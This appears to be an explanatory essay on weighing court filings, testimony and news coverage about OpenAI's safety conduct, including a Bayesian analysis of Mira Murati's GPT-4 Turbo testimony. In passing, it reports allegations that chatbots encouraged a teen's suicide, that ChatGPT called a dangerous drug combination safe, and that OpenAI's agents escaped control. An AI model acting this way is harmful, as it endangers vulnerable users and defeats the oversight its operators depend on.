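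Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On May 26, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the case. The claims set aside for that phase concern competition and advertising, and OpenAI has counterclaims against Musk. Winning the appeal would probably give Musk another chance to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity. A court could decide the appeal and the remaining claims without examining how OpenAI tests its models.

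### What a settlement shows

Companies often settle claims that they expect to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing a suit and paying $500 million, and that a trial would cost $30 million in legal fees. Fighting would cost $80 million on average, so paying $60 million to end the case makes sense even if the developer did nothing wrong. A developer might also settle to keep embarrassing test records out of court. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied, and the agreement typically states that the company admits no wrongdoing.

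The public often can't see the terms of a settlement. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides, but did not disclose what they would pay. Sometimes even another defendant can't see the terms. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that Musk's AI company sued Apple and OpenAI together, then settled with Apple, and that the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms.

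Settlements with a government are often more useful, because they tend to be public and may commit the company to specific changes. If OpenAI settled with California by promising to keep hacking tests off the internet, readers would learn what the state considered most important and could later check whether OpenAI complied. The settlement still wouldn't show whether OpenAI had been careless in July.

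### What a finding on safety would be worth

The usual civil standard of proof, more likely true than not, is much lower than the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge who is 55 percent sure that a company skipped a required safety review must find that it did, while a judge who is 45 percent sure must rule for the company. Reporters would call the company liable in one case and cleared in the other, although the two judges almost agree. A plaintiff can also lose after proving that the company skipped the review, for instance by failing to show that this caused any harm.

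A finding on safety conduct would still deserve more weight than any complaint, declaration or brief that either side wrote to win the case. The judge or jury has no stake in the result, has seen both sides' evidence and heard the cross-examination, and has had to answer a specific question. A company's plain admission can be just as convincing, but the court will already have taken it into account.

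A University of Chicago study from the 1950s gives some evidence of how reliable court findings are. Researchers asked judges how they would have decided about 4,000 civil cases that juries had tried, and judge and jury agreed on liability in roughly four out of five. If the two were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would have been right about 89 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 8. The real ratio is probably lower, since judge and jury hear the same witnesses and can be misled together. But even a ratio of 5 would make a finding much stronger evidence than an ordinary allegation, which deserves a ratio of about 1.5.

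By early December 2026, no court had made a finding about a frontier developer's safety conduct in Musk's suit, in the California and Florida suits against OpenAI, or in Anthropic's dispute with the government. Judge Lin's ruling on Anthropic's access to deployed models came closest, but she made it without a trial, and it did not cover how well Anthropic had tested the models. The appeals court's later ruling against Anthropic concerned the government's decision. A court may have made such a finding in a less prominent case.

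California's suit could eventually produce written court findings about OpenAI's conduct. A judge would probably try the case without a jury, because the state's supreme court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in unfair competition cases of this kind. Either side could then ask for a written decision explaining the facts behind the ruling. If the state pressed its allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs, the judge might have to say which it did.

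## Weighing one claim: GPT-4 Turbo and the safety review

Sam Altman is accused of falsely telling Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the deployment safety board. The board was an internal body, shared with Microsoft, that reviewed models before release. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. No judge or jury has decided whether Altman misled Murati.

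Three people discussed the accusation under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. It is worth weighing in detail because it was one of the few in that case about the review of a particular model.

### From Sutskever's memo to Altman's reply

The oldest known version is in the memo that Ilya Sutskever compiled for OpenAI's independent directors in autumn 2023. One section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and the DSB is the deployment safety board. A director who read that heading in 2023 could reasonably have assumed that Sutskever had asked Kwon for his opinion.

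When Sarah Eddy questioned him for OpenAI in October 2025, Sutskever agreed that every screenshot in the section came from Murati and said he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. Eddy asked whether Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and Sutskever answered that he got this from Murati and believed it. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

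Eddy then asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. Sutskever said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought secondhand knowledge could be useful as "an invitation for further investigation". At several points in the memo he had suggested people the directors might talk to, but he didn't know whether they had done so and had never discussed it with them. His testimony about this accusation is therefore evidence only of what Murati told him in 2023.

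Jurors watched Murati's recorded deposition on May 6, 2026. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that the new model did not need to go through the board. A lawyer asked whether that was the truth, "as you understand it", and she said "No." She said she had checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman and found that their accounts "were not the same thing", which she called "misalignment". She said she made sure the model went through the board, to be safe.

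Murati took part in both conversations, so her account is much better evidence than the memo. But she did not claim to have heard what Kwon told Altman, and the lawyer asked only for her understanding.

The jury also heard from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had received the memo. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her testimony that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly cited the legal department. The article doesn't explain how she knew, and she could have learned it from the memo or from Murati, who had spoken to the directors. The article also connects the episode to the release in India, which TechCrunch describes as a separate matter involving GPT-4. If McCauley merged the two, she was probably recalling things she had heard about, but if the reporter merged them, the mistake is no evidence about her memory.

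Altman testified on May 12. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and that he answered, "I believe so." DW reports that Molo also asked whether he had misled people in business, and that he eventually replied, "I do not think so." Neither outlet quotes him on GPT-4 Turbo. An honest executive and a dishonest one would both give these answers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

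The lack of a more specific reply is at most slight evidence against Altman. If his own lawyers chose not to ask him about GPT-4 Turbo, it may have been because he had no good explanation. But they could also have skipped it because the case did not depend on the model and an answer would have invited more questions from Molo.

The closest thing to an answer from Kwon supports Murati, but it reached the public indirectly. In March 2025, Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* published an account of Altman's firing. thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter post summarizing that account, that OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. The summary doesn't make clear whether Kwon told this to Hagey or to Murati at the time. If he told Murati, the denial is part of her story and adds nothing to her testimony. thezvi presumed that Murati was a source for the article.

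### Four claims in one

The accusation combines four claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

1. Altman told Murati that the lawyers had cleared the model to skip the board.
2. The lawyers had not done so.
3. Altman knew they had not.
4. The model skipped the review.

| Source | Altman said it | It was untrue | Altman knew | The model skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Heard so from Murati | Heard so from Murati | Could only infer it | Did not know |
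| Murati | Was in the conversation | Heard a different account from Kwon | Could only infer it | Made sure the board reviewed it |
| McCauley | Probably heard so from others | Probably heard so from others | Could only infer it | No reported answer |
| Kwon | No reported answer | Reportedly denied giving the advice | No reported answer | No reported answer |
| Altman | No reported answer | No reported answer | Denied misleading people in general | No reported answer |

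The claim that Altman said it is the best supported, because Murati heard him and there may also be a document. The newsletter post reports that screenshots from Murati's Slack, a workplace messaging service, backed up most of the memo's examples. If a screenshot shows Altman telling her about the lawyers' advice, it would be nearly enough to settle this point without relying on her memory.

The statement's truth depends on a conversation that Murati doesn't describe hearing. Her visit to Kwon is good evidence that, when she asked him, he did not take the position Altman had described. But he may have given Altman a looser answer earlier and become more careful once Murati, the chief technology officer, came to check. A lawyer has good reason to avoid being known for letting a model skip a safety review. Altman may also have talked to someone else. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was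 sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time, Sutskever couldn't remember. If Kwon had already changed jobs, "the legal department" could have meant a different lawyer.

The evidence that Altman knew his statement was false is the weakest of all. Sutskever wrote "lying" and McCauley called Altman dishonest, but neither is known to have had any information about what he believed. Murati's "No" answered a question about whether he was telling the truth, and people often say that someone wasn't telling the truth when the person was only mistaken. If Kwon had said that the rules did not strictly require a review but that he would advise one, an impatient executive might have reported this as "legal says we don't need it". That would be careless and misleading but not quite a lie, and it would explain everything Murati noticed.

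Murati's wider testimony makes an innocent slip somewhat less likely. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If he did this habitually, he probably did it on purpose at least some of the time. But this is her judgment of his habits, so it doesn't give us a second witness to the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

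The best evidence contradicts the accusation that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the safety review. Murati, who was in a position to know, testified that she sent the model through the board. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo nevertheless asked the nonprofit expert David Schizer to assume, among other facts, that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Jurors had already heard Murati testify otherwise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially saw even odds that the model had skipped review, and thought Murati's testimony ten times more probable if it had not. That reader should now put the chance that it skipped review at about 9 percent.

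It is not entirely clear what "made sure" covers. Peters does not report whether the board finished its review before OpenAI released the model, or how closely it looked. The board's own records would show whether it had finished by then and might show how thorough it was.

Only the last of the four claims is about whether OpenAI carried out a review, but the other three still matter for its safety conduct. If Murati is right, the chief executive was ready to release a model without review, and the review took place because a colleague didn't take his word about the lawyers. A safeguard like that depends on someone checking every time. According to the newsletter's summary of the *Journal* article, Altman also said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, found that it had approved only one. That example seems to rest on Toner's own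 checking rather than Murati's, although it comes through a newspaper and then a newsletter.

### Putting numbers on Murati's testimony

Probability theory has a standard formula, a form of Bayes' rule, for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds describe the reader's belief before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it after. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

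The first two claims together are that Altman told Murati something untrue about the lawyers' advice. A reader who knows only that someone has made this accusation might think it 30 percent likely to be true, which gives prior odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

The reader then has to estimate the likelihood ratio. If the claim is true, there might be a 60 percent chance that Murati would testify as she did, because she could also have forgotten the episode or preferred to stay vague. If the claim is false, there might be a 10 percent chance that she would give the same testimony because of a misunderstanding, a faulty memory or malice. The ratio is 60 / 10, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 6 gives posterior odds of about 2.57, or a probability of about 72 percent (2.57 / 3.57).

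The conclusion depends heavily on the reader's starting point. With the same ratio of 6, a reader who began at 10 percent should end at 40 percent, and one who began at 60 percent should end at 90. Two people can therefore agree about Murati's reliability and still disagree about the claim because they already had different opinions of Altman.

General evidence about Altman's honesty belongs in that starting point. DW reports that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman wasn't trustworthy. Their opinions don't show what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, but they could justify starting above 30 percent. However, several of those officials had worked closely with Murati or read the memo, so a reader who raises the prior because of their opinions and then multiplies by 6 for Murati's testimony may be counting some of her information twice.

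Murati's interests also affect the ratio. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which could gain investors or staff if people lost confidence in Altman. A reader who gives weight to this might put the chance that she would testify the same way if the claim were false at 15 percent instead of 10. The ratio then falls to 4, and the probability that the claim is true falls to about 63 percent.

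A much larger discount would be hard to justify. Murati gave Sutskever this account in 2023, when she still worked for OpenAI, so she cannot have invented it to help a company that did not yet exist. She had other motives then. She had been complaining about Altman's management for at least a year, and the directors named her interim chief executive when they fired him. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and said the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" after his removal.

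Field reports that Murati was also the first to sign the letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. She could reasonably have done that for a man who had misled her about a safety review, because she feared the company would collapse and had already dealt with the GPT-4 Turbo problem by getting the model reviewed. Toner testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". Even if Toner is right, that doesn't make Murati's account of the lawyers wrong, since its main point seems to have stayed the same while her public position changed.

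Murati's statement that the model did go through the board also has some value as evidence, because a witness who only wanted to hurt OpenAI could have left it out. But it makes her look like the responsible one, so it wasn't entirely against her interest.

According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's lawyers also played recorded testimony from Murati and McCauley in their own case, to show that the company's leaders believed they needed huge outside investment. Lawyers often use the helpful parts of a difficult witness's testimony, so OpenAI wasn't conceding the rest. But it would have been awkward to tell jurors that Murati was generally dishonest while asking them to believe her about the need for investment.

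### Counting one source three times

Suppose a reader now adds the other two sources, giving the memo a ratio of 1.5 and McCauley's testimony a ratio of 2. If all three sources were independent, the combined ratio would be 6 × 1.5 × 2, or 18. The odds would rise from 0.43 to about 7.7, and the probability to about 89 percent.

That figure is wrong to the extent that Sutskever and McCauley were repeating Murati. Multiplying ratios is valid only when each new piece of evidence is still more probable if the claim is true, given everything the reader already knows. Once we know that Murati was making this accusation in 2023, we would expect a memo built from her screenshots to include it, and a director who read the memo to repeat it, whether or not she was right. If she misunderstood Kwon, both accounts contain the same misunderstanding.

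The mistake matters more than the gap between 72 and 89 percent suggests. It cuts the reader's estimate of the chance that Altman did not tell Murati anything untrue from 28 percent to 11 percent. That removes more than half of the reader's remaining doubt, even though the reader has learned nothing new about the conversation with the lawyers.

The memo still has some value because it dates Murati's account to 2023, before the lawsuit and before she had a company of her own. That makes her less likely to have invented it later, so a reader might lower the chance that she would give this testimony if the claim were false from 10 percent to 8. The ratio then rises from 6 to 7.5, and the result rises to about 76 percent. This treats the memo as evidence of when Murati first told the story, which Sutskever actually knew.

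McCauley's testimony is harder to weigh because it isn't clear whom she had spoken to. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that she was only repeating Murati or the memo and a 20 percent chance that she had checked separately, perhaps with Kwon. The ratio for her testimony might then be about 1.1 instead of 2, which would bring the total to about 78 percent. Her answer to "How do you know that?" at her deposition could change this number a lot. If she said Kwon had told her directly, the ratio might be well above 2.

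Altman lied only if he also knew that what he said was untrue. If a reader accepts the 78 percent chance that he made an untrue statement, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he knew it was untrue if he made it, the chance that he lied is about 47 percent. That reader could reasonably think Altman probably misinformed Murati but be undecided about whether he lied to her. Harrison Dupré noted that the statement was false as Murati understood it, a qualification that is easy to lose when someone shortens her testimony to one word.

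The most valuable new evidence would come from Kwon. A message he sent Altman before Murati came to see him would bear on whether the statement was untrue and whether Altman knew. Sworn testimony from Kwon would help too, but Peters describes him as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, a position that gives him a reason not to contradict Altman. His testimony would therefore deserve a lot of weight if he supported Murati, but if he supported Altman, a reader would have to decide whether he was correcting her or protecting his employer.

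### Findings, legal form or knowledge

Careful readers of court papers disagree about which ones to believe. Some accept only what a judge or jury has found. They have no finding about GPT-4 Turbo to rely on, because the Musk verdict was based on when he sued.

This caution is defensible. It would be unfair to fire or fine Altman on evidence that his lawyers had little reason to challenge, and a newspaper shouldn't report as fact that he lied.

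But a reader who waited for a finding before forming a view would have to give Murati's testimony no weight, although she described two conversations she took part in. A safety researcher deciding whether to work at OpenAI, or an official deciding whether to trust its statements about reviews, can't wait for a finding that may never come. A company could also keep such readers uninformed forever by settling every case.

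Others rank sources by legal form: findings first, then testimony, declarations and unsworn papers. This method is quick and hard to skew toward a preferred answer, and it correctly places Murati's deposition above Sutskever's memo. But it ranks McCauley's deposition equal to Murati's, although only Murati is known to have asked Kwon. It would also rank an unsworn 2023 email from Kwon to Altman below both depositions, even though that email could be the best evidence in the dispute.

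A third approach is to ignore the type of document and ask how the speaker knows, what the speaker stands to gain and who has tested the statement. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, this means rating Murati's testimony separately on each of the four claims. She is a strong witness on what Altman told her, a fair one on whether it was true and a weak one on what he knew. She is also the best available witness that the review took place. Separate ratings fit the evidence better than one grade for her whole deposition.

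This approach takes more work and leaves more room for bias. Readers who dislike Altman will tend to treat the fact that Murati runs a competitor as irrelevant, while his admirers will treat it as decisive. It helps to apply the same standard to everyone. A reader who trusts Murati less because she runs a competitor should trust Altman less by at least as much, since he was a defendant and runs the company in question. McCauley had voted to fire Altman and had a reason to defend that decision. Sutskever had voted the same way, but he had a reason to protect OpenAI because he owned shares in it.

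Legal form still matters because it affects what readers can find out about a witness's knowledge. A lawyer for the other side questioned Sutskever, which is how we know he never asked Kwon. So it seems best to start with a default weight for the type of document, then adjust it for the particular statement. Insisting on a legal finding makes more sense when the decision is whether to punish someone.

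The ratios in the table are rough guesses for an average factual statement about a company's safety conduct. A firsthand account of a specific event can warrant a ratio two or three times the one in the table, and a repeated rumor warrants a ratio close to 1 in any kind of paper.

| Kind of paper | Default weight | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Very low (about 1.5) | The allegation quotes a document that anyone can check, or the defendant later admits it | It concerns motive or knowledge, or relies on an unnamed source whose job is unclear |
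| Declaration | Moderate (about 3) | The signer describes what they saw, and an opponent with access to the facts does not contradict it | The statement is a broad denial or an opinion, or conflicts with the signer's deposition |
| Deposition | Moderate (about 4) | The questions establish how the witness knows, or the answer hurts the witness's own side | The witness is repeating someone else, or only a short excerpt is public |
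| Internal document used as an exhibit | Fairly high (about 5) | Someone involved wrote it before the dispute, and the full text is available | The author was passing on a rumor or trying to persuade, or a lawyer has cut the quotation |
| Amicus brief | Very low on a company's conduct (about 1.5) | A named signatory was present and says so, or the brief cites documents that anyone can check | Many people signed one text without saying who saw what |

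## How news coverage merges the categories

Most people learn about court papers from the news, which often leaves out the details that help a reader judge how much a claim proves. A sentence in a complaint, an answer in a deposition and a judge's finding can all be reported simply as a statement that a company did something. The mistakes described in this section mostly make a claim look more certain than it was in the court paper.

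### Attribution that covers half the claim

Reporters mark an allegation with a phrase such as "the lawsuit claims", which is easy to cut to save space. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) opened by stating as fact that ChatGPT had "coached" him, and attributed the claim to the lawsuit a paragraph later. The family's lawyers quote long passages from the chats, which OpenAI could check against its own records, so the quotations are probably accurate. "Coached" is a judgment about what those passages show, and a court may have to decide whether it is fair.

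Headlines often attribute one claim and state the next as fact. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* continues with "And a 24-Year-Old Paid With Her Life". The second half asserts that the rushed testing caused a death, which is probably the hardest thing the family has to prove.

Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* goes on to say this happened "because clicks matter more than care". It applies "allegedly" to the loosening, which readers can largely check because the Raines' lawyers reproduce OpenAI's older and newer rules for how its models should behave. It states the motive without that qualifier, though nobody outside the company can check it.

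The same thing happens inside articles. Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* attributes its most serious accusation with the words "the suit claims". But just before that, it describes Altman moving the launch date and employees worrying about safety without attributing either to the suit. A reader would naturally take these descriptions as established background, although the complaint covers the same events.

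Many people never open the article. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024) studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and estimated that people had shared about 75 percent of the links without clicking on them first.

### Stronger verbs

Peters reported Mira Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo for The Verge and printed the lawyer's question in full. The lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she said "No." Yet the subheading and the first sentence both say she testified that Altman "lied" to her. "Lied" implies that Altman knew his statement was false, which is the part of the accusation with the least evidence. The exchange appears at the end of the first paragraph, so readers who get that far can correct the verb themselves.

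The next day, Harrison Dupré retold the story for Futurism and linked to The Verge. Her text is in some ways more careful than its source. She puts "reportedly" before the testimony and writes "incorrectly told her" instead of "lied". But the headline describes Murati as "Admitting" things under threat of perjury, which makes an accusation against someone else sound like a concession. The article also leaves out Murati's statement that she made sure the model went through the safety board, so a reader could easily conclude that it hadn't.

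Verbs such as "reveal", "admit" and "note" imply that what follows is true, while "say" and "allege" leave the question open. Tech Policy Press wrote that the Raines' suit "notes" that Altman personally overruled safety staff. The article had used "alleged" one sentence earlier, so the change was probably just for variety, but a reader who saw only the second sentence would think the point was settled.

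### What happened to the filing afterwards

News organizations are much better at reporting that someone has filed a paper than at reporting what the court did with it. Reuters, NBC San Diego, The Decoder and Firstpost all covered the brief that twelve former OpenAI employees submitted in April 2025. The judge refused it in a footnote to a longer order, and the refusal received hardly any coverage. Someone who searches for the brief today will probably find a dozen articles about what it argued and may never learn that the court refused it.

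Older research found similar gaps in coverage of injury suits. Daniel Bailis and Robert MacCoun (1996) compared 249 articles from five American news magazines, published between 1980 and 1990, with data on actual cases. The magazines greatly exaggerated how often disputes went to trial, how often plaintiffs won at trial and how much juries awarded. They gave little space to settlements, although most such disputes end that way.

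In *Distorting the Law* (2004), William Haltom and Michael McCann examined the coverage of a woman who sued McDonald's after spilling hot coffee on herself. In 1994 a jury awarded her almost $2.9 million. The judge later cut this to $640,000 and the two sides settled privately, but people remember the first figure. Haltom and McCann partly blamed business groups that publicized such cases. They also blamed ordinary news habits, since a person, an accident and a large sum make a better story than evidence about how hot the coffee was.

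Neither study covers AI companies, and both mostly concern print journalism from before 2000. The reporting habits they describe would still favor a complaint over an answer, because a complaint has a victim and a villain and is available within hours. OpenAI's answer to California will probably be mostly numbered denials, and few reporters will write about it.

### One week of testing, in four complaints

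The clearest case of circular reporting concerns the safety tests of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* published an account of the tests, and the *Sun Journal* reprinted it. In it, three unnamed people said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The tests took one week. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

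The *Post* also spoke to a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests. He agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said the week was long enough to finish. The team had done dry runs beforehand and had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The *Post* did not report that Altman overruled anyone.

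Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* summarized the *Post*'s story within days. It included the official's defense of the tests, though it mocked it, and it didn't mention Altman overruling anyone either.

The Raine family's lawyers, Edelson PC, make that accusation in their *First Amended Complaint*. They attribute the claim about a single week to "reports". In the next paragraph, they allege without naming a source that safety staff demanded more time and that "Altman personally overruled them". In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office made the same allegation in the same four words. Its lawyers footnoted only the quotation about the party, citing Futurism's summary instead of the *Post*.

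Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* then reported the passage as part of the state's case. That month the accusation also appeared in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

| Detail | *Washington Post* story | Raine complaint | Florida complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
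| Length of the tests | One week, which an official called sufficient | One week in place of months of "planned" evaluation | One week in place of the months "required" |
| The word "squeezed" | From an official who was defending the tests | The team "later admitted" it | The team "later admitted" it |
| "Vaunted new preparedness protocol" | The reporters' own phrase | In quotation marks, as if employees had said it | In quotation marks, as if employees had said it |
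| Ilya Sutskever's resignation | He had been absent since November 2023 | Part of an "exodus" that the launch "triggered" | The rushed review "led to" it |
| Altman overruled safety staff | Not in the story | Alleged without a source | Alleged without a source |

Florida's complaint has a paragraph about the "squeezed" tests that matches one in the Raines' amended complaint almost word for word, and it cites the Raines' original complaint elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that Florida's lawyers copied the paragraph.

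Both complaints also omit a remark in the *Post* that employees expected the model to pass, and both rely on William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. The *Post* reports that he resigned in February 2024, about three months before the launch, so he can't have been describing the final week of GPT-4o tests firsthand.

Some claims in this chain are much better supported than others. The tests almost certainly took about a week, since an official defending them said so (Fortune (2024) gives nine days). People who were in a position to know disagree about whether a week was enough. The accusation against Altman has no known source, though the Raines' lawyers may have one they haven't named. Fortune (2024) had reported that Altman pushed to launch a different model, o1, when many staff thought it wasn't ready. This makes the accusation about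 GPT-4o more plausible but isn't evidence of what happened that May.

Counting repeated complaints separately overstates the evidence. Suppose a reader starts at 30 percent and gives each complaint the default likelihood ratio of 1.5. One complaint raises the estimate to 39 percent. If three more only repeat the first, the estimate should stay at about 39 percent, but counting all four separately would raise it to 68 percent.

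### Other circles in Florida's complaint

Florida also alleges that a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, died after ChatGPT told him that a combination of drugs was safe. The footnote cites a Futurism article, published less than three weeks earlier, about a lawsuit by his parents. The state credits that suit for some of the details but states the central one without attribution. It was repeating a private allegation reported by a news site, but many readers would trust the allegation more because it came from a state.

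Copying a story can make one witness look like two. Florida's complaint says Altman told "the OpenAI president" in 2023 that lawyers had excused a new model from safety review. The state's source is an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*. OpenAI's president is Greg Brockman, but the story is almost certainly the one Murati told under oath, with the wrong job title. A reader who trusted the complaint might think Brockman had confirmed her account.

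The same paragraph quotes the reply of OpenAI's general counsel when someone asked about the supposed advice: "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." If *The New Yorker* and the complaint quoted the reply correctly, it supports Murati's account. A reader who thought it 78 percent likely that Altman had told her something untrue could reasonably raise that estimate, but the reply is much weaker evidence that he lied.

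Florida's lawyers were, in a sense, open about all this. They made their allegations on information and belief, except those about the defendants' public statements, and footnoted their news sources far more fully than California did. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* noted in one clause that the state was quoting *The New Yorker*, which was enough to keep readers from counting the magazine and the complaint as two sources.

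### Why a complaint is safer to repeat than a source

A newspaper that prints a source's false accusation can generally be liable for defamation as if it had made the accusation itself. Court papers are an exception. The fair report privilege usually protects a news organization that accurately describes what someone alleged in court, even if the allegation is false. The privilege exists because the public has an interest in what its courts are doing and few people can go and watch. Section 47(d) of California's Civil Code protects a "fair and true report" of a judicial proceeding.

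Some American courts used to withhold the fair report privilege until a judge had acted on the complaint, because they worried that anyone could file an accusation just to get it into the papers. New Jersey's supreme court abandoned that limit in *Salzano v. North Jersey Media Group* (2010), and courts have generally moved toward protecting reports of a complaint from the day it is filed.

The privilege covers only accurate reports, so reporters have a reason to write "the suit alleges". A reporter who presents the accusation as fact may lose the protection. But courts mostly ask whether the gist of the report was accurate, so no one is likely to lose a lawsuit over a slightly stronger verb in a headline.

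Less helpfully, the privilege also makes it easier for news outlets to repeat accusations that nobody has confirmed. Before *The Washington Post* could print what its three unnamed sources said, its editors had to decide whether to believe them. Once a lawyer had written in a complaint that Altman overruled his safety staff, any outlet could report the accusation without finding a source for it. The lawyer is largely safe from a defamation suit too, so an accusation can spread widely among people who would face few consequences if it turned out to be wrong.

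### What readers remember

Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed people newspaper headlines about made-up political candidates. Some headlines accused a candidate of something, such as a link to the Mafia, and others only asked whether the accusation was true. The question damaged people's impression of the candidate almost as much as the accusation. Even a headline denying the accusation did some harm. The participants read only briefly and knew nothing else about the candidates, while most people already have an opinion of Altman, so the effect on him is probably smaller.

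Reading the article doesn't always correct the impression left by a misleading headline. When Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave people accurate articles with misleading headlines, the headlines still affected what readers remembered or concluded.

Time can make this worse through the sleeper effect, in which a message from a doubtful source becomes more persuasive over the following weeks because people forget their reason for doubting it faster than they forget the message. Psychologists argued for decades about whether the effect was real. G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) combined the available experiments and found that it occurs, but only under certain conditions. It was stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message, and when they had the ability or motivation to think about what they read.

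Those conditions match an attentive reader of a story that opens with the accusation and names the lawsuit further down. The experiments mostly used sources that people had good reason to distrust. Readers have less reason to distrust a plaintiff's complaint, so they also have less doubt to forget. Still, starting the sentence with "according to the lawsuit" is easy and probably helps. Writing down who made a claim also helps readers who expect to use it later, because they are likely to forget the source.

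### Summaries written by machines

One machine-written summary of Murati's testimony said that the safety board "was bypassed", the opposite of what she had said. The error may have come from the news coverage, which often mentions skipping the board. The correction is one short sentence, and some articles leave it out.

The best evidence on this kind of error comes from summaries of scientific research. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of research papers by ten language models. They looked for places where a limited result, such as "the treatment worked in this group of patients", had become a general one, such as "the treatment works". Some of the best-known models made this error in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to be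 accurate made the problem worse.

The qualifications in a deposition are of the same type as those in a research paper. The phrase "as you understand it" limits Murati's answer much as "in this group of patients" limits a medical result, and writers can easily cut either phrase to keep a summary short.

AI assistants also make attribution errors when they answer questions about the news. In a 2025 study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 of these answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Serious sourcing faults, such as a missing or wrong attribution, affected 31 percent, and major inaccuracies affected 20 percent.

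Florida's complaint cites this study as showing that about 45 percent of such inquiries "produce errors and misrepresent news content". The complaint omits that the 45 percent includes answers whose only serious fault was in their sourcing.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. The current ones may do better, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models they tested tended to overgeneralize more than the older ones. For now, it makes sense to use a machine summary to find the right page of a transcript and then read that page.

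### What careful coverage looks like

Smalley's report for The Record on California's suit shows that a reporter can keep the categories apart on the day of filing. She wrote that the suit "alleges" that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office about losing control of the company's agents, so readers can tell that they are reading the state's account of what the officials said. She also linked to the complaint, included OpenAI's reply and noted that it came through CNBC.

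Even Smalley's report slightly overstates the allegation. It describes the lawsuit as alleging that OpenAI "ignored" signs that its agents had escaped, but at least one passage of the complaint reads "ignored or missed". A reader who followed Smalley's link could find the difference in a minute or two.

Other outlets kept allegations separate from established facts under similar pressure. WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the accusations to the suit and gave readers the full complaint. After the Musk verdict, the Daily Journal said in its headline that jurors never reached the allegations about the nonprofit mission. The Florida Attorney General's press release was less careful. It began with "alleging" but then quoted the attorney general stating as fact that OpenAI and Altman had ignored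 safety warnings.

Court files sometimes repeat what the news reported first. The *Post*'s sources spoke two years before Florida sued, and Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements before any witness in the Musk case described them. Florida's lawyers relied on reporters for much of what they allege about Altman. A news story based on documents, or on several people who were present, can be much better evidence than the complaint that cites it.

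### Tracing a claim back to the docket

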